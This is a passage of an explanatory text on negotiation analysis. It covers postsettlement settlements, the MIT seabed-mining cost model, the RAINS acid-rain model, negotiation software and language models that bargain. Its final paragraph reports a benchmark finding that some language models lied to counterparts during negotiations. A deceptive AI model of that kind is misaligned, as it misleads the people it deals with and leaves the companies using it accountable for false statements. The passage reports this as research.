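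Raiffa also assisted Fisher with talks on the 1995 conflict between Peru and Ecuador. Eleven influential people without official positions, such as former ministers and retired military chiefs, spent a week in Cambridge, Massachusetts, inventing possible solutions. Fisher ruled out any attempt to claim advantage. The participants were supposed to go home and argue for new approaches, and Raiffa reports that in interviews they seemed to have done so. Ecuador's president and Peru's foreign minister publicly praised Fisher's contribution. Their praise is encouraging, but the governments made peace for many reasons, and nobody can say how much the brainstorming influenced them.

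### Improving a deal after signing it

Many negotiators will not tell an outsider their limits before they have a deal. Raiffa proposed in *Post-settlement settlements*, a column for *Negotiation Journal*, that they bring in the analyst afterwards. The parties negotiate on their own and sign. The analyst then learns both sides' preferences and looks for another agreement that both like better. If either party rejects the new agreement, the signed deal stands.

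Suppose Ana and Ben have signed at $220,000 with an immediate handover. Ana would accept the three-month delay at any price above $205,000, because the delay is worth $15,000 to her. Ben would accept it at any price below $215,000, because it costs him $5,000. The analyst might propose $210,000, which would make each of them $5,000 better off than under the signed deal.

The signed deal is the fallback for both of them, so neither has to tell the analyst the worst terms they would originally have accepted. The range of possible prices is also narrower. If they had negotiated the sale and the delay together from the start, they could have settled anywhere from $185,000 to $235,000, a range of $50,000. After signing, the range is only $10,000.

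### Whether people accept the improvement

Bazerman, Russ and Yakura (1987) tested the idea in the laboratory with pairs who had already reached an agreement. When the pairs looked for a better one, they could often improve the result for both sides. This fits the wider evidence that first agreements leave joint gains unused. The experiment is weaker evidence about business, because people in an experiment have no signed contract to endanger and no superiors to answer to.

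Other negotiators have turned down better agreements, including students who bargained with the help of software in an experiment that Kersten and Noronha cite. The two results are compatible, because negotiators understand why an agreement is better when they find it together, but have to trust an expert's numbers when they hear of it from him.

### Why few negotiators try it

Many people have never heard of postsettlement settlements. In Safari Books Online's *Postsettlement settlements*, a teacher of negotiation praises the idea's simplicity but reports never having met a businessperson who knew about it.

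Those who do know about it have reasons to hesitate. Asking to reopen a contract can look like regret, or like an attempt to win a further concession. A manager who has told her board that she got an excellent deal may not want an analyst to find a much better one. The parties also have to pay the analyst and explain their preferences to him before they know whether any improvement is possible. If a union's members have already voted for a contract, its leaders may have to call a second vote.

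The parties can avoid some of these drawbacks by doing without the analyst. Weiss, in *Congratulations, You Reached Agreement. Now Can You Make It Better?*, describes the step as a pause before the parties carry out the agreement, to ask each other whether they could improve it. They could write the pause into the original contract, with a clause that the deal stays in force unless both sign a replacement. Asking would then be routine and would not suggest that either side was unhappy. But two guarded people may still miss a trade that an analyst who knew both sides' preferences would see.

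### How expecting an analyst changes the bargaining

Parties who know that an analyst will review their deal may be more guarded while negotiating it. In the earlier table of the negotiator's dilemma, Ana and Ben earned $25,000 each if both were open and $20,000 each if both were guarded. Suppose an analyst always reviews their deal and splits any improvement equally. If both are guarded, they overlook the delay, but the analyst finds it and each earns $25,000 after all. If only one is open, the guarded one still earns $45,000. Being guarded is now more attractive, because two guarded parties still get the gain from the delay.

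This does no harm as long as the analyst comes and both accept his proposal. If Ben refuses the second round, they keep the poorer deal that their caution produced. They may also haggle so hard over the price that they never sign a deal, which would leave the analyst nothing to improve. That risk at least gives them a reason to settle first.

Arbitration can weaken that reason because the arbitrator supplies an agreement when the parties fail to. In a study of Canadian public-sector contracts, Janet Currie and Sheena McConnell (1991) found that disputes were more common where the law provided for arbitration than where it allowed strikes. But the prospect of a settlement by an outsider can also moderate demands. In the experiment in *Negotiation under possible third party settlement*, people first produced something of value and then bargained over how to divide it. When a third party might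 settle the division, their first offers followed their contributions more closely and they needed fewer rounds. They probably expected the third party to care about who had produced what. If so, an analyst can encourage reasonable opening offers by announcing which standard of fairness he will use.

Once the parties know the rule, they also know how to exploit it. Suppose companies A and B know that Altman will apply Nash's rule. With their true fallbacks of 40 and 20 points, A scores 85 and B scores 65. If only A exaggerates, claiming a fallback of 50, A scores 90 and B scores 60. If only B exaggerates, claiming 40, they score 75 each. But if A claims 92 and B claims 60, Altman will find no agreement that satisfies both and will wrongly advise them to give up.

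Parties can also lie to an analyst after signing. If Ana says the delay is worth only $6,000 to her, the analyst will think she needs at least $214,000 and will propose about $214,500. She then gains $9,500 from the change, and Ben gains $500. If she says $4,000, the delay appears to cost Ben more than it benefits her, so the analyst drops it and she gains nothing. But she risks only the improvement, because she keeps the signed deal either way.

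Altman does not fully answer this in his letter. He writes that he will assume his clients are honest, since there is no point in paying him for false information. That holds for a client who wants to understand her own preferences, but not for one who wants a larger share. An analyst can ask for evidence of fallbacks, such as the dealer's written offer to Ana, and keep it from the other side. He can check a client's stated trade-offs by asking her to choose between complete packages, as the union did with the city. He can also wait until after the signing to help, when a lie can do less damage. But a city and a union that bargain every three years will learn to expect his help, and may begin to hold back trades for him to find.

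## Using a shared computer model when the facts are disputed

A neutral analyst can look for good agreements only if the parties agree on what effects each agreement would have. In the 1970s, governments had to decide what companies should pay for mining the deep ocean floor, although nobody had run a commercial mine there. Some delegations expected huge profits, while others thought a company might barely earn back its investment. A team at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology (MIT) helped break the deadlock with a computer model of a mine's costs and earnings. The model contained no information about anyone's preferences, unlike programs that help negotiators score and exchange offers.

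### A dispute over profits nobody had made

About 150 countries took part in the Third United Nations Conference on the Law of the Sea, which met from 1973 to 1982 to write rules for nearly every use of the sea. The ocean floor interested them because of nodules, small lumps of manganese and iron that also contain nickel, copper and cobalt. *A theoretical analysis of the Law of the Sea negotiation* (Kikugawa, 1999) reports that John Mero, in an influential 1965 book, estimated that the Pacific alone held 1.66 trillion tons of nodules and expected no major problems in adapting existing equipment to mine them. In 1967, Malta's ambassador to the UN proposed treating the deep seabed as the "common heritage of mankind". The developing countries, which bargained together as the Group of 77, would not accept the rest of the treaty without an agreement on mining.

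Companies would pay an international authority, which would share the proceeds among nations. The delegates argued over three kinds of payment. A fee is a fixed sum. A royalty is a percentage of sales, which a company owes even when it loses money. A profit share rises and falls with earnings, so the authority bears some of the risk. Suppose a mine sells $250 million of metal in a year and makes a $10 million profit. A 4 percent royalty would take the whole profit, while a 40 percent profit share would take $4 million.

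Lance Antrim, who worked on the MIT model, describes the negotiations in a chapter of Nyhart (1985), *Coastal Zone and Continental Shelf Conflict Resolution*. The developing countries believed the high forecasts and wanted a large total payment over the life of a mine. The industrial countries worried about mines that would be barely profitable, and wanted companies to keep more of their income in the early years. Tommy Koh of Singapore chaired the group that had to reconcile them. Vague wording had helped the two governments at Camp David get past some of their disagreements, but Koh's group had to agree on a specific royalty rate.

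### What the model calculated

J. D. Nyhart, a professor of management and ocean engineering, led the MIT team. The work began in an experimental course on law and engineering, and the first version of the model took more than a day to calculate by hand. The American government's ocean agency then paid the team to put it on a computer. The intended users were American officials who wanted to know how regulations would affect mining companies.

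A user enters assumptions such as water depth, nodule richness, the distance to port and the price of each metal. The program works out what equipment the mine would need, including the pumping power and the number of ore ships, and estimates its cost. It then sets out income and spending year by year and calculates the internal rate of return, which is the discount rate at which the project's future income, valued in today's money, equals its costs. A company can compare this rate with what it could earn by investing elsewhere.

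*Deep Ocean Mineral Mining* (Doelling 1978) reports results for a typical mine that collects three million tons of nodules a year. The company would spend about $560 million before it sold anything. After that it would take in about $258 million a year, two-thirds of it from nickel, and pay about $100 million in running costs. Its return would be 18.14 percent.

The return depended heavily on the assumptions. It fell to 9.51 percent if revenue was a quarter lower, to 15.01 percent if capital spending was a quarter higher, and to 12.95 percent if there was a two-year delay between building the mine and opening it. Each camp could therefore use the same program to support its forecasts, depending on what it believed about metal prices.

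### From an American tool to a common one

James Sebenius, then an economist in the US Commerce Department, received an early draft of the model and saw that the delegates could use it to compare payment proposals. He told Elliot Richardson, head of the American delegation, about it. The developing countries had good reason to distrust a model that the American government had paid for and American negotiators were promoting.

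The team and its supporters therefore held a workshop on a Saturday, away from UN premises, hosted by the Neptune Group, church organizations that tried to help the negotiations. The MIT team spent a full day explaining the model to delegates and company representatives and answering questions. Some European mining companies criticized the model, partly because it gave outsiders an independent source of information about their business. Antrim writes that their criticism, and the team's replies, helped convince delegates from developing countries that the model would not be biased against them.

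Ambassador Evensen of Norway, whom those delegates respected, then asked the team to test his own payment proposal. After hearing the results, he thanked the team and said he would use the findings to revise the proposal. Antrim thinks this secured the model's acceptance. Evensen had publicly changed his position because of a calculation, and nobody could accuse him of giving in to the other side.

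### Testing the proposals

Between 1977 and 1979, delegations proposed more than a dozen serious payment schemes. In 1979 the Americans tested the latest draft under 14 sets of assumptions and found that its payments would burden barely profitable mines relatively more than very profitable ones. They suggested lowering payments for weak projects and raising them for strong ones. A revised Norwegian proposal partly did this.

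Koh's advisers then tried out scores of possible compromises on a small version of the model, which ran on an Apple II computer. Former members of the MIT team, now with the American delegation, operated it, and the Americans agreed that only Koh's group would see the results. The larger computer at MIT ran the final tests. Koh's scheme had a $500,000 application fee and a minimum payment of $1 million a year. The other rates rose once a company had recovered its investment with interest:

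| Payment | Before recovery | After recovery |
|---|---|---|
| Royalty on metal sales | 2 percent | 4 percent |
| Share of mining profit, up to a 10 percent annual return on investment | 35 percent | 40 percent |
| Share of the next part, up to a 20 percent return | 42.5 percent | 50 percent |
| Share of anything above that | 50 percent | 70 percent |

The profit share applied only to a company's profit from mining itself, not from shipping or refining. The scheme counted at least a quarter of the company's total profit as mining profit.

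Suppose a company with figures close to the typical mine's has spent $540 million on development, which it writes off over ten years. It sells $260 million of metal a year and pays $100 million in running costs. In an early year it would owe about $5 million in royalties and $10 million in profit share. After recovering its investment, it would owe a total of about $30 million a year. If metal prices fell by a quarter in the early years, its payment would drop from $15 million to about $7 million. Under a plain royalty that raised the same $15 million before the fall, it would still owe $11 million.

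The final tests used six sets of assumptions, from a costly mine with flat metal prices (A) to a cheap one with high and rising prices (F). Set C was close to the typical mine but had a lower return because it assumed no borrowing. The payments are totals over 25 years, in 1976 dollars.

| Assumptions | Return before payments | Return after payments | Total payments |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 7.0 percent | 6.1 percent | $258 million |
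| B | 9.8 percent | 8.6 percent | $429 million |
| C | 15.4 percent | 13.8 percent | $574 million |
| D | 21.7 percent | 19.5 percent | $1,015 million |
| E | 22.3 percent | 20.2 percent | $1,792 million |
| F | 26.6 percent | 23.9 percent | $1,964 million |

The best mine would pay more than seven times as much as the worst. But the scheme was not easier on weak mines by every measure, because the payments took about 13 percent of the return in A and only 10 percent in F.

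Like other contingent agreements, the scheme let people with different forecasts accept the same terms. A delegate who predicted F would expect the authority to receive nearly $2 billion, and a company that feared A would expect to pay $258 million. They could disagree about the price of nickel in 1995 as long as they trusted the same calculation of what each price would mean.

### How much the model contributed

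Antrim quotes a former American negotiator who credited the model with breaking the deadlock. The negotiator thought it showed that the industrial countries had exaggerated some of their economic fears and that some of the developing countries' demands would have made mining unprofitable. Antrim helped build the model, so he has an interest in how it is judged. The delegates had also done much of the work themselves. A United Nations record from earlier in 1979 describes the level of the authority's revenue as probably the only open question about the companies' payments. Most of the testing at the conference came that summer, so it probably did more to settle the rates than to shape the overall design. But delegates had been learning from the model since 1978, and nobody can say how far they would have got without it.

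The best evidence that the payment terms were acceptable came two years later. After reviewing the treaty for a year, the Reagan administration produced a long list of changes it wanted, and the list did not include those terms.

### What became of the scheme

The United States rejected the treaty in 1982 anyway, as did Britain, Italy and West Germany. *Making Rules for Governing Global Commons* (Bräuninger and König, 2000) attributes the refusal largely to the new International Seabed Authority's decision-making rules, under which the industrial countries feared being outvoted. The industrial countries also objected to limits on production and to an obligation to sell mining technology to developing countries. The model could not help with these objections, because they concerned who would control the seabed.

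In 1994 a further agreement gave the industrial countries looser production limits and more weight in the Authority's decisions. It also replaced the detailed rates negotiated by Koh's group with general principles requiring payments to be fair to both sides, comparable with those for mining on land, and simple to administer. No company ever paid a royalty under the 1979 scheme.

The Authority has been trying to turn these principles into new rates, and in 2018 it commissioned another model from MIT. This time there were rival models, and DSM Observer's *Trying to Grasp the Financial Model* (2019) compares MIT's with an African, a Chinese and a German one. The African model assumed a cobalt price nearly 30 percent above the next highest forecast, apparently because of a recent spike that had since passed. According to the Chinese model, royalties should not exceed 2 percent. The models also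 calculated the royalty at different stages between the seabed and the refined metal, so even an agreed rate could have meant different payments.

In slides for the International Seabed Authority, MIT (2022) listed the aims of a fair system, including enough revenue, an adequate return for investors, and no advantage or penalty for seabed mines compared with mines on land. The researchers added that every option under discussion could meet these aims if delegates chose suitable rates. The delegates still had to decide how much revenue was enough. The scope of the analysis was also a choice. A report from the International Seabed Authority (2022) explains that the model includes the cost of monitoring the environment but not the cost of damaging it, which is now central to the dispute.

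The talks were still going on in early 2026. Berman, Owley and Broad (2026) describe the mining regulations as under negotiation, and argue that international law requires a moratorium until scientists understand the environmental effects. Greenpeace (2026), which campaigns against the industry, reports that the Authority has not approved any contracts for commercial mining.

### Acid rain in Europe

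Governments used a model called RAINS for longer. Scientists at IIASA, the institute Raiffa had directed, built it in the 1980s. Sulfur from power stations in one European country falls as acid rain on others. RAINS uses emissions to calculate how much sulfur lands in each area, compares that amount with what the local soils and lakes can tolerate, and estimates what it would cost each country to emit less. Spector cites it as an excellent example of a model that helps negotiators understand an issue and test proposals.

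A 1985 treaty had asked every country to cut its sulfur emissions by the same 30 percent. This was simple but wasteful, because a ton of sulfur does more damage from some places than from others, and some countries can remove it more cheaply. For the next treaty, signed in Oslo in 1994, the negotiators used RAINS to look for the cheapest set of national cuts that would close 60 percent of the gap between actual and tolerable pollution. Politicians chose the 60 percent target and bargained over the results. Britain, for example, agreed to an 80 percent cut but got until 2010 to make it. Spector warns that negotiators may find the solutions from such models ideal but unrealistic unless someone also analyzes what each government can accept.

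Unlike the MIT team, the scientists who built RAINS did not have to overcome the suspicion that they worked for one delegation, because their institute, IIASA, had members on both sides of the Cold War.

### When a shared model helps

*The computer as mediator* (Sebenius, 1982) examined four negotiations that used models, including the seabed talks. Sebenius concluded that a model can do some of a mediator's work if it appears independent and credible. Negotiators can learn from it, use it to set the agenda, and find joint gains by testing proposals on it. It also lets them leave an entrenched position without conceding to an opponent. A delegate who has demanded a high royalty for years can explain to his government that, according to the model, nobody would build a mine on those terms. Evensen's revision is an example.

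In the seabed case, the model's apparent independence mattered more than its actual independence. American money paid for the model, and its operators moved between MIT and the American delegation. The delegates trusted it because they could read its assumptions, question its builders, and have them change any number. It also arrived when the delegates had no other detailed source of information, and it was not designed to support any one proposal.

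Sebenius found that models may be irrelevant where negotiators' values or ideologies clash, and the treaty's later history fits his conclusion. Two delegates can accept the same estimate of a mine's profits and still disagree about who should receive them if one believes that the seabed belongs to all nations and the other believes that anyone may mine it.

### How shared models go wrong

A model can also lead the parties to argue about its assumptions instead of the terms. The MIT team had little competition in 1978, but in 2019 there were four models, and the supporters of each had a different number to defend. Even a single shared model needs constant checking. *Updated financial model for deep-sea mining makes more sense, fewer dollars* (Thaler, 2024) describes puzzling manganese prices in the Authority's model, which Thaler thought extremely important to the coming talks.

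Delegations with few economists may also be unable to check the results. Paul Engo of Cameroon, who chaired the committee on seabed matters, complained in 1978 that experts had drawn the delegates into calculations based on fictitious data and reduced them to "mere spectators". The MIT team answered questions from every delegation, but only Koh's group saw the results of the scores of compromises tested in 1979. Keeping the results private let his advisers explore freely, but everyone else could judge only the finished proposal.

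Nyhart later proposed that negotiators build the model themselves. In *The Elements of Negotiation Management*, Nyhart and Samarasan (1987) argue that building it together would keep attention on the issues instead of the parties' positions, expose unrealistic private assumptions and improve relations. They present this as a hypothesis and do not test it. They also recognize that senior negotiators rarely have time to master complex modeling, so the software would have to be very easy to use. The seabed delegates did not build the model they used, but they accepted it once they could examine it.

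Exact figures can hide how little anyone knows. The return of 18.14 percent came from nearly 200 assumptions about an industry that did not exist, and a quarter less revenue would have cut it almost in half. All six of Koh's final tests assumed that a company would open a mine and run it for 25 years. The delegates agreed on rates to half a percentage point, but nobody went on to build the mines.

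## Choosing software to support a negotiation and judging its results

A negotiation support system, unlike the MIT team's model of a seabed mine, works with the parties' preferences. It helps them score, exchange or improve offers, and some newer programs bargain on a party's behalf. Analysts began using computer models to help one side prepare in the 1960s, and researchers started building systems for both sides in the 1980s. The systems differ in what they do and in who has to agree to use them, though many of them do more than one of these jobs:

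| Type | What the program does | Who has to use it | Example |
|---|---|---|---|
| Preparation tool | Scores possible deals for one party | That party | A spreadsheet |
| Offer exchange | Carries scored offers between the parties | Both parties | Inspire |
| Improvement | Searches both sides' private scores for better deals | Both parties | ICANS, Smartsettle |
| Automated agent | Makes and answers offers itself | One party or both | Research agents, language models |

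### Scoring offers for one side

A spreadsheet is enough for the first job. The police union could enter the four issues of its template, its points for each option and its minimum of 44. Suppose the city offers a 4 percent raise, two officers in half the cars, reinstatement without back pay and three weeks of vacation. The union's negotiator selects those options, and the sheet shows a total of 64 points. The city then says it cannot afford the third week. The sheet shows that giving it up would lower the union's score by 6 points, while two officers in 80 percent of cars would raise it by 12, so she can propose that swap immediately.

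She can also change the weights to see whether her conclusion depends on a rough guess. If she enters her best estimates of the city's points, the sheet can list the contracts that look better for both sides, as Ulvila's models did for the American team before the talks on the Philippine bases. She can do all this without the city's consent or knowledge.

### Inspire

Inspire, the system in which students represented a musician and other fictional clients, began as a website for teaching and research. Kersten and Noronha (1997), in *Negotiation Via the World Wide Web*, report that people from more than 50 countries conducted 281 negotiations on it in its first ten months. Most of them represented either Itex, which makes bicycle parts, or Cypress, which builds bicycles. The two companies have to agree on price, delivery, payment and the return of defective parts, and there are 180 possible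 contracts. Each player learns which direction is better for the company on each issue, but decides alone how much each issue matters.

A negotiation on Inspire goes through four steps:

1. Each player rates the issues, then the options within each issue.
2. Each player rates several complete contracts, and the program adjusts the points to fit these ratings as closely as possible.
3. The players exchange offers, with or without a message. Every offer covers all four issues. The program shows each player the score of every offer on that player's own scale and draws a graph of the concessions so far.
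4. When they agree, the program checks whether the contract is efficient. If not, it shows them up to five contracts that improve on it. They can choose one, propose something else or keep what they have.

The second step calculates points for each contract term from ratings of whole contracts. Suppose a buyer rates four contracts that differ only in price and returns policy. She gives 100 to a low price with generous returns, 70 to a low price with strict returns, 40 to a high price with generous returns and 0 to a high price with strict returns. The two low-price contracts average 85 and the two high-price ones average 20, so the low price is worth 65 points. By the same method, generous returns are worth 35. These points reproduce all four of her ratings to within 2.5. A much larger gap would suggest that she had rated carelessly or that the two issues interact, contrary to the program's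 assumption.

Neither player sees the other's points. The program uses both sets only in the last step, when it shows the players contracts instead of scores. It does not recommend counteroffers, because its designers were studying how people from different cultures bargain and strong advice might have hidden the differences.

### From ICANS to Smartsettle

ICANS gives advice during the bargaining. Thiessen and Loucks (1992), in *Computer-Assisted Negotiation of Multiobjective Water Resources Conflicts*, described it as a way to help parties in disputes over water. According to its patent, *Computer-based method and apparatus for interactive computer-assisted negotiations*, the parties first agree on a list of issues. Each party then privately enters the range of outcomes it would consider on each issue, how its satisfaction changes across that range, and how it trades one issue against another.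 A central computer at a neutral site collects these entries.

The computer then looks for a "common base", a single contract that gives every party at least as much as its own latest proposal, while keeping any party's largest gain as small as possible. If the parties accept the common base, the computer looks for the contract that makes the smallest gain any party receives over it as large as possible.

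Suppose companies A and B are still dividing their three territories, and each has made a proposal that would give it 60 points. The common base is a division worth 60 to each, and ICANS improves it to 75 each, which is on the efficient frontier. If A had instead held out for 70 points and B had come down to 50, the common base would be 70 and 50, and the improvement would produce 85 for A and 65 for B. ICANS adds 15 points to each score in both cases. The parties therefore settle most of the contest over shares when they make the proposals that lead to the common base, and a tough bargainer keeps her advantage.

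The rule also depends on the ranges the parties enter, because the computer measures satisfaction as a proportion of the distance from a party's worst outcome to its best. If an improvement is worth $90,000 in total and the parties can divide it with a cash payment, each gets $45,000 when both have entered ranges of $300,000. If one party stretches its range to $600,000 by including outcomes nobody expects, a dollar counts for half as much on its scale, so the rule gives it $60,000 and the other party $30,000. A facilitator can limit this by questioning implausible ranges.

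An honest but hurried party may say nothing about its trade-offs, in which case ICANS assumes that the range on every issue matters equally to it. The police union would then have 25 points for each of its four issues instead of 40, 30, 20 and 10. The three packages it values equally at 70 would score 60, 75 and 50, and the union might choose a long vacation over the patrol cars its members care about.

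Ernest Thiessen, one of the inventors, later sold an internet version, first called One Accord and then Smartsettle. In *Beyond Win-Win in Cyberspace*, Thiessen and McMahon demonstrate One Accord on an invented dispute between a state environmental agency and a paper mill that has polluted a river. With a facilitator's help, the parties write out the agreement they want, leaving blanks for seven unresolved issues, such as the type of scrubber, a subsidy and a temporary closure of the plant. They score the issues in private and exchange complete packages. Each party can also secretly mark a package as acceptable. If both mark the same one, they have a deal, and otherwise nobody learns of the concession.

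The two sides agree on everything except whether the agency will guarantee the scrubber, and a guarantee leaves no room for compromise. One Accord finds a different package that is worth as much to each side as its own final offer, so both can accept it without backing down. The mill has privately concluded that it could make good use of a shutdown that the agency wants, and differences like this give the program room to find trades. The program then suggests a package worth nearly $90,000 more to the mill, with a similar gain for the agency. The example shows clearly how the method works, but it isn't evidence of how often it works, because its preferences are invented and Thiessen ran the company.

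### How an automated agent bargains

An automated agent needs rules for making offers, estimating what the other side wants and deciding when to accept. *The current state of automated negotiation theory* (Vente, Kimmig and colleagues, 2020) describes the usual setting for research on such agents, in which two agents take turns and each can accept the last offer, make another or end the talks.

Suppose the police union gives its points to an agent and allows 28 rounds. A simple offer rule sets a target of 100 points at the start and lowers it by 2 points a round, reaching the union's minimum of 44 in the last round. In round 15 the target is 70, the score of the three packages that the union used earlier to learn the city's priorities.

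The union likes the three contracts equally, so the agent offers the one the city probably prefers. To estimate the city's preferences, it can compare each of the city's offers with the one before, assuming that people hold firm on what matters most to them. Suppose the city has never moved on pay or vacation, has changed its position on the suspended officers a quarter of the time and its figure for the cars three-quarters of the time. The agent then estimates that the city gives pay and vacation a third of the weight each, the suspended officers a quarter and the cars a twelfth. If the agent also assumes that the city's ranking on every issue is the reverse of the union's, the three contracts are worth about 63, 8 and 58 points to the city. The agent proposes the first, which has a 4 percent raise, two officers in 80 percent of cars, reinstatement without back pay and two weeks of vacation.

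A common rule is to accept any offer that scores at least as much as the agent's own next proposal would. If the city now offers a 2 percent raise, two officers in 80 percent of cars, reinstatement without back pay and two weeks of vacation, the offer would score 46 for the union. That is above the union's minimum but below the agent's current target, so the agent refuses. If the city repeats the offer every round, the agent will accept it in round 27, when the target has fallen to 46.

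A city that knew the rule would wait. The agent could keep its target above 95 until well past halfway and drop it steeply at the end, but then the two sides may run out of rounds. Vente and colleagues note that an agent should be predictable to its user, who has to trust it, but that an opponent who can predict it can exploit it. More elaborate agents therefore try to estimate the opponent's deadline, how fast it concedes and how likely it is to accept a given offer. Researchers also test agents by simulating many negotiations in which the other negotiators can switch to whichever strategy has been earning the most.

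### Experiments with and without software

Software can increase the total gain from an agreement or the user's share of that gain, and a test that reports only the user's result doesn't show which happened. Ana gains an extra $5,000 if she and Ben discover the three-month delay, and also if she persuades him to pay $225,000 for an immediate handover. Ben gains $5,000 in the first case and loses $5,000 in the second.

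*Using Computers to Realize Joint Gains in Negotiations* (Rangaswamy and Shell, 1997) describes the best-known early test, which measured whether pairs found the trades that increase the total. The test used Negotiation Assistant, an "electronic bargaining table" similar to Inspire. Users score their preferences, exchange offers and messages over a network, and receive suggestions for improvement after they agree. In a simulated sale, 34 pairs negotiated face to face or by email and 68 pairs used the system. Rangaswamy and Shell report that only 4 of the 34 reached an agreement that used the available trades, compared with 29 of the 68. The difference is unlikely to be due to chance. But more than half of the pairs who had the system still missed the trades, and the result doesn't show which part of the system helped the others.

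Delaney, Foroughi and Perkins (1997) tried to separate the effects of advice from those of electronic messaging. They compared pairs who had no computer, pairs who had a program that advised them on possible contracts, and pairs who had both the advice and electronic messages. The advice seems to have produced most of the improvement in joint results. This fits other evidence on missed trades, since people who assume the other side wants the opposite of what they want will not correct the mistake merely by sending more messages.

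Thiessen and McMahon also cite a study at Cornell, where ICANS was developed, in which the system raised each party's result in a complicated case by 16 percent on average. Both sides gained, so the total must have grown. But Thiessen co-wrote that study, so it isn't independent evidence.

Programs that model the facts of a dispute have had weaker results in the laboratory. In *Experiment with Simulation Models in Water-Resources Negotiations*, people representing hydroelectric power, farming and flood control had to agree on when to release water from two reservoirs. A simulation model helped them find policies that met specific requirements but did little to help them understand the river system. A later experiment based on the Colorado River, *Accessibility of computer-based simulation models in inherently conflict-laden negotiations*, varied how much access negotiators had to such a model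 and found no significant difference in the quality of their solutions or their satisfaction. Experiments of this kind can't reproduce the years that the seabed delegates had to question their model.

### Improvements that Inspire's users refused

Most Inspire users who were told that a better deal existed kept the one they had. Cray and Kersten (1999), in *Negotiating Inefficient Compromises*, studied 528 users who had reached an agreement between December 1996 and September 1998. For 210 of them, the agreement was already efficient. The program told the other 318 that it could offer contracts at least as good for both sides, but only 66 of them (21 percent) chose to continue. About 40 of those ended up with an efficient contract, so roughly seven in eight of the 318 did not.

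Distrust of the scores did not seem to be why users rejected the improvements. Of those who refused to continue, 65 percent had called the scores extremely or very useful, compared with 60 percent of those who went on. It also did not matter how friendly the counterpart had seemed, how many messages the users had written or how much time was left before the deadline. Those who continued had made more offers and had more often attached messages to them. Cray and Kersten suspect that exchanging offers builds momentum. The users who continued may also have struggled to reach a deal and been less satisfied with it, or they may simply have been more persistent.

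*Rational Inefficient Compromises in Negotiation* suggests other reasons for the refusals. Kersten and Mallory point out that a negotiator may willingly use a computer and distrust it again only when it recommends changing the result of a difficult negotiation. Some people take part in an experiment because they feel pressed to, and want to go home once they have a deal. Inspire's early users were not paid, and the students among them were not graded on the result, so they had little reason to spend another evening negotiating over bicycle parts. Their refusals are therefore poor evidence of what a company would do with $90,000 at stake.

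Some researchers had argued that negotiators who accept seemingly inefficient deals care about something missing from the template, such as fairness or being finished, and that their deals are efficient once the analyst counts that too. Kersten and Mallory object that if an analyst may add a new issue after the fact to explain any choice, every agreement becomes efficient and the word no longer distinguishes good deals from bad ones.

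### Support systems in real disputes

There is little evidence from outside the laboratory. Carmel, Herniter and Nunamaker described real labor contract talks in an electronic meeting room, where the parties had both computers and mediators. They thought it might be the first case study of its kind, and wrote that support systems had very little effect on labor negotiations in practice.

Smartsettle's best-known case is a small claim in England. British newspapers reported in 2019 that two people had used a version of the program called Smartsettle One to settle a three-month dispute over an unpaid bill of about £2,000 in less than an hour. That version deals with a single sum of money. Each party makes visible and hidden offers, and the program announces a settlement when the hidden offers meet. The speed is impressive for a dispute of that size. But the parties had only money to divide,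 so the case did not involve the search for trades that ICANS was designed to support, and we don't know how quickly a human mediator could have settled it by phone.

The sellers of One Accord recommended it for disputes with many issues and large sums. Parties to such disputes usually keep the terms confidential, and they can't negotiate the same contract a second time without the software. Anyone considering it for one of these disputes has to rely mostly on simulations to judge its results.

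### People bargaining with a language model

Language models, the programs behind chatbots, have changed the field because they can negotiate in ordinary conversation. In *From Overload to Convergence* (Parmar and Silpasuwanchai, 2026), 32 people played a tenant negotiating a lease with GPT-4 as the landlord. Each person negotiated over one, three, five and seven issues, such as pets or which utilities the rent would cover. They did this first without help and then with a display that estimated what the landlord might accept.

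The display starts with all seven options on an issue equally likely. When the landlord proposes one, the program multiplies that option's probability by 0.8, those of its neighbors by 0.4 and the rest by 0.1, then rescales them to total 100 percent. If the landlord proposes the fourth option, that option rises to 40 percent, the two next to it go to 20 percent each and the other four fall to 5 percent each. If the landlord proposes it again, the figures become 64, 16 and 1 percent. The full rule also allows for erratic proposals and lowers the probability of options outside the range the landlord has proposed. The screen then shades green the options that the landlord seems likely to accept and that are good enough for the tenant.

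Without the display, the tenants' results held steady up to three issues but fell sharply at five and seven, while with it they showed no significant decline. The combined result for tenant and landlord also rose, so the display did more than shift money from one to the other. With the display, agreements were 12.4 points closer to the efficient frontier at seven issues, 5.5 points closer at three, and almost no closer at one.

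Everybody did four negotiations without the display before using it, so practice may account for part of the improvement. The researchers chose this order because people who had seen the display could not forget what it had taught them. Another group that did all eight negotiations unaided would have shown how much practice contributes. A landlord can also skew the display toward its favorite option by repeatedly demanding it, because the updating rule treats whatever the landlord proposes as a sign of where agreement lies. The tenant's scores limit this effect, because the program does not shade options that are bad for her.

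### Contests between language models

*PieArena* (Zhu, Cui and colleagues, 2026) is a benchmark that measures the total gain and a negotiator's share of it separately. Its exercises are adapted from a business school's negotiation courses. Two negotiators exchange messages for up to six rounds, each with private scores and a private BATNA. The researchers narrowed 326 models to 13, partly by checking whether a model would walk away when no deal could suit both sides.

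The study measured the total by having copies of the same model negotiate a job offer with each other, and compared the results with those of 23 pairs of trained students. It also tested each model with a planning aid that prompts the model to track what the other side seems to want and to set a goal for every round.

| Negotiators | Share of the possible total gain | With the planning aid |
|---|---|---|
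| Student pairs | 87 percent | not tested |
| GPT-5 | 96 percent | 97 percent |
| Grok 3 | 85 percent | 96 percent |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 80 percent | 90 percent |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 75 percent | 86 percent |

The aid helped weaker models much more than strong ones, which suggests that weaker negotiators lose most by tracking the other side's preferences poorly. The tenants' display and the simple agent's opponent model are also meant to track these preferences. Companies have since released stronger models, so the gap between the best of them and the students has probably grown.

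To measure shares, the researchers had students bargain against GPT-5. When only the price of a property was at stake, the students got about 40 percent of the gain and GPT-5 about 60 percent. In a job negotiation with several issues, the students got 54 percent, but the difference from an even split could easily be due to chance. They had finished a semester of negotiation training and had just been coached on this kind of problem. So a person who bargains with a model like GPT-5 over price alone should expect to get the smaller share, while a well-prepared person can do about as well as the model when there are several issues to trade.

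Zhu and colleagues also had other language models judge how often each negotiator lied. Gemini 3 Pro lied in about 40 percent of cases and Grok 4 in about 11 percent. Lying was often more frequent when price was the only issue, perhaps because claims about costs and rival offers are hard to check. Even the largest possible difference in lying was associated with only about 3 percentage points more of the gain. A company that negotiates through a model may be responsible for what it tells suppliers, so it has reason to check how often the model lies before looking at how much it gains.

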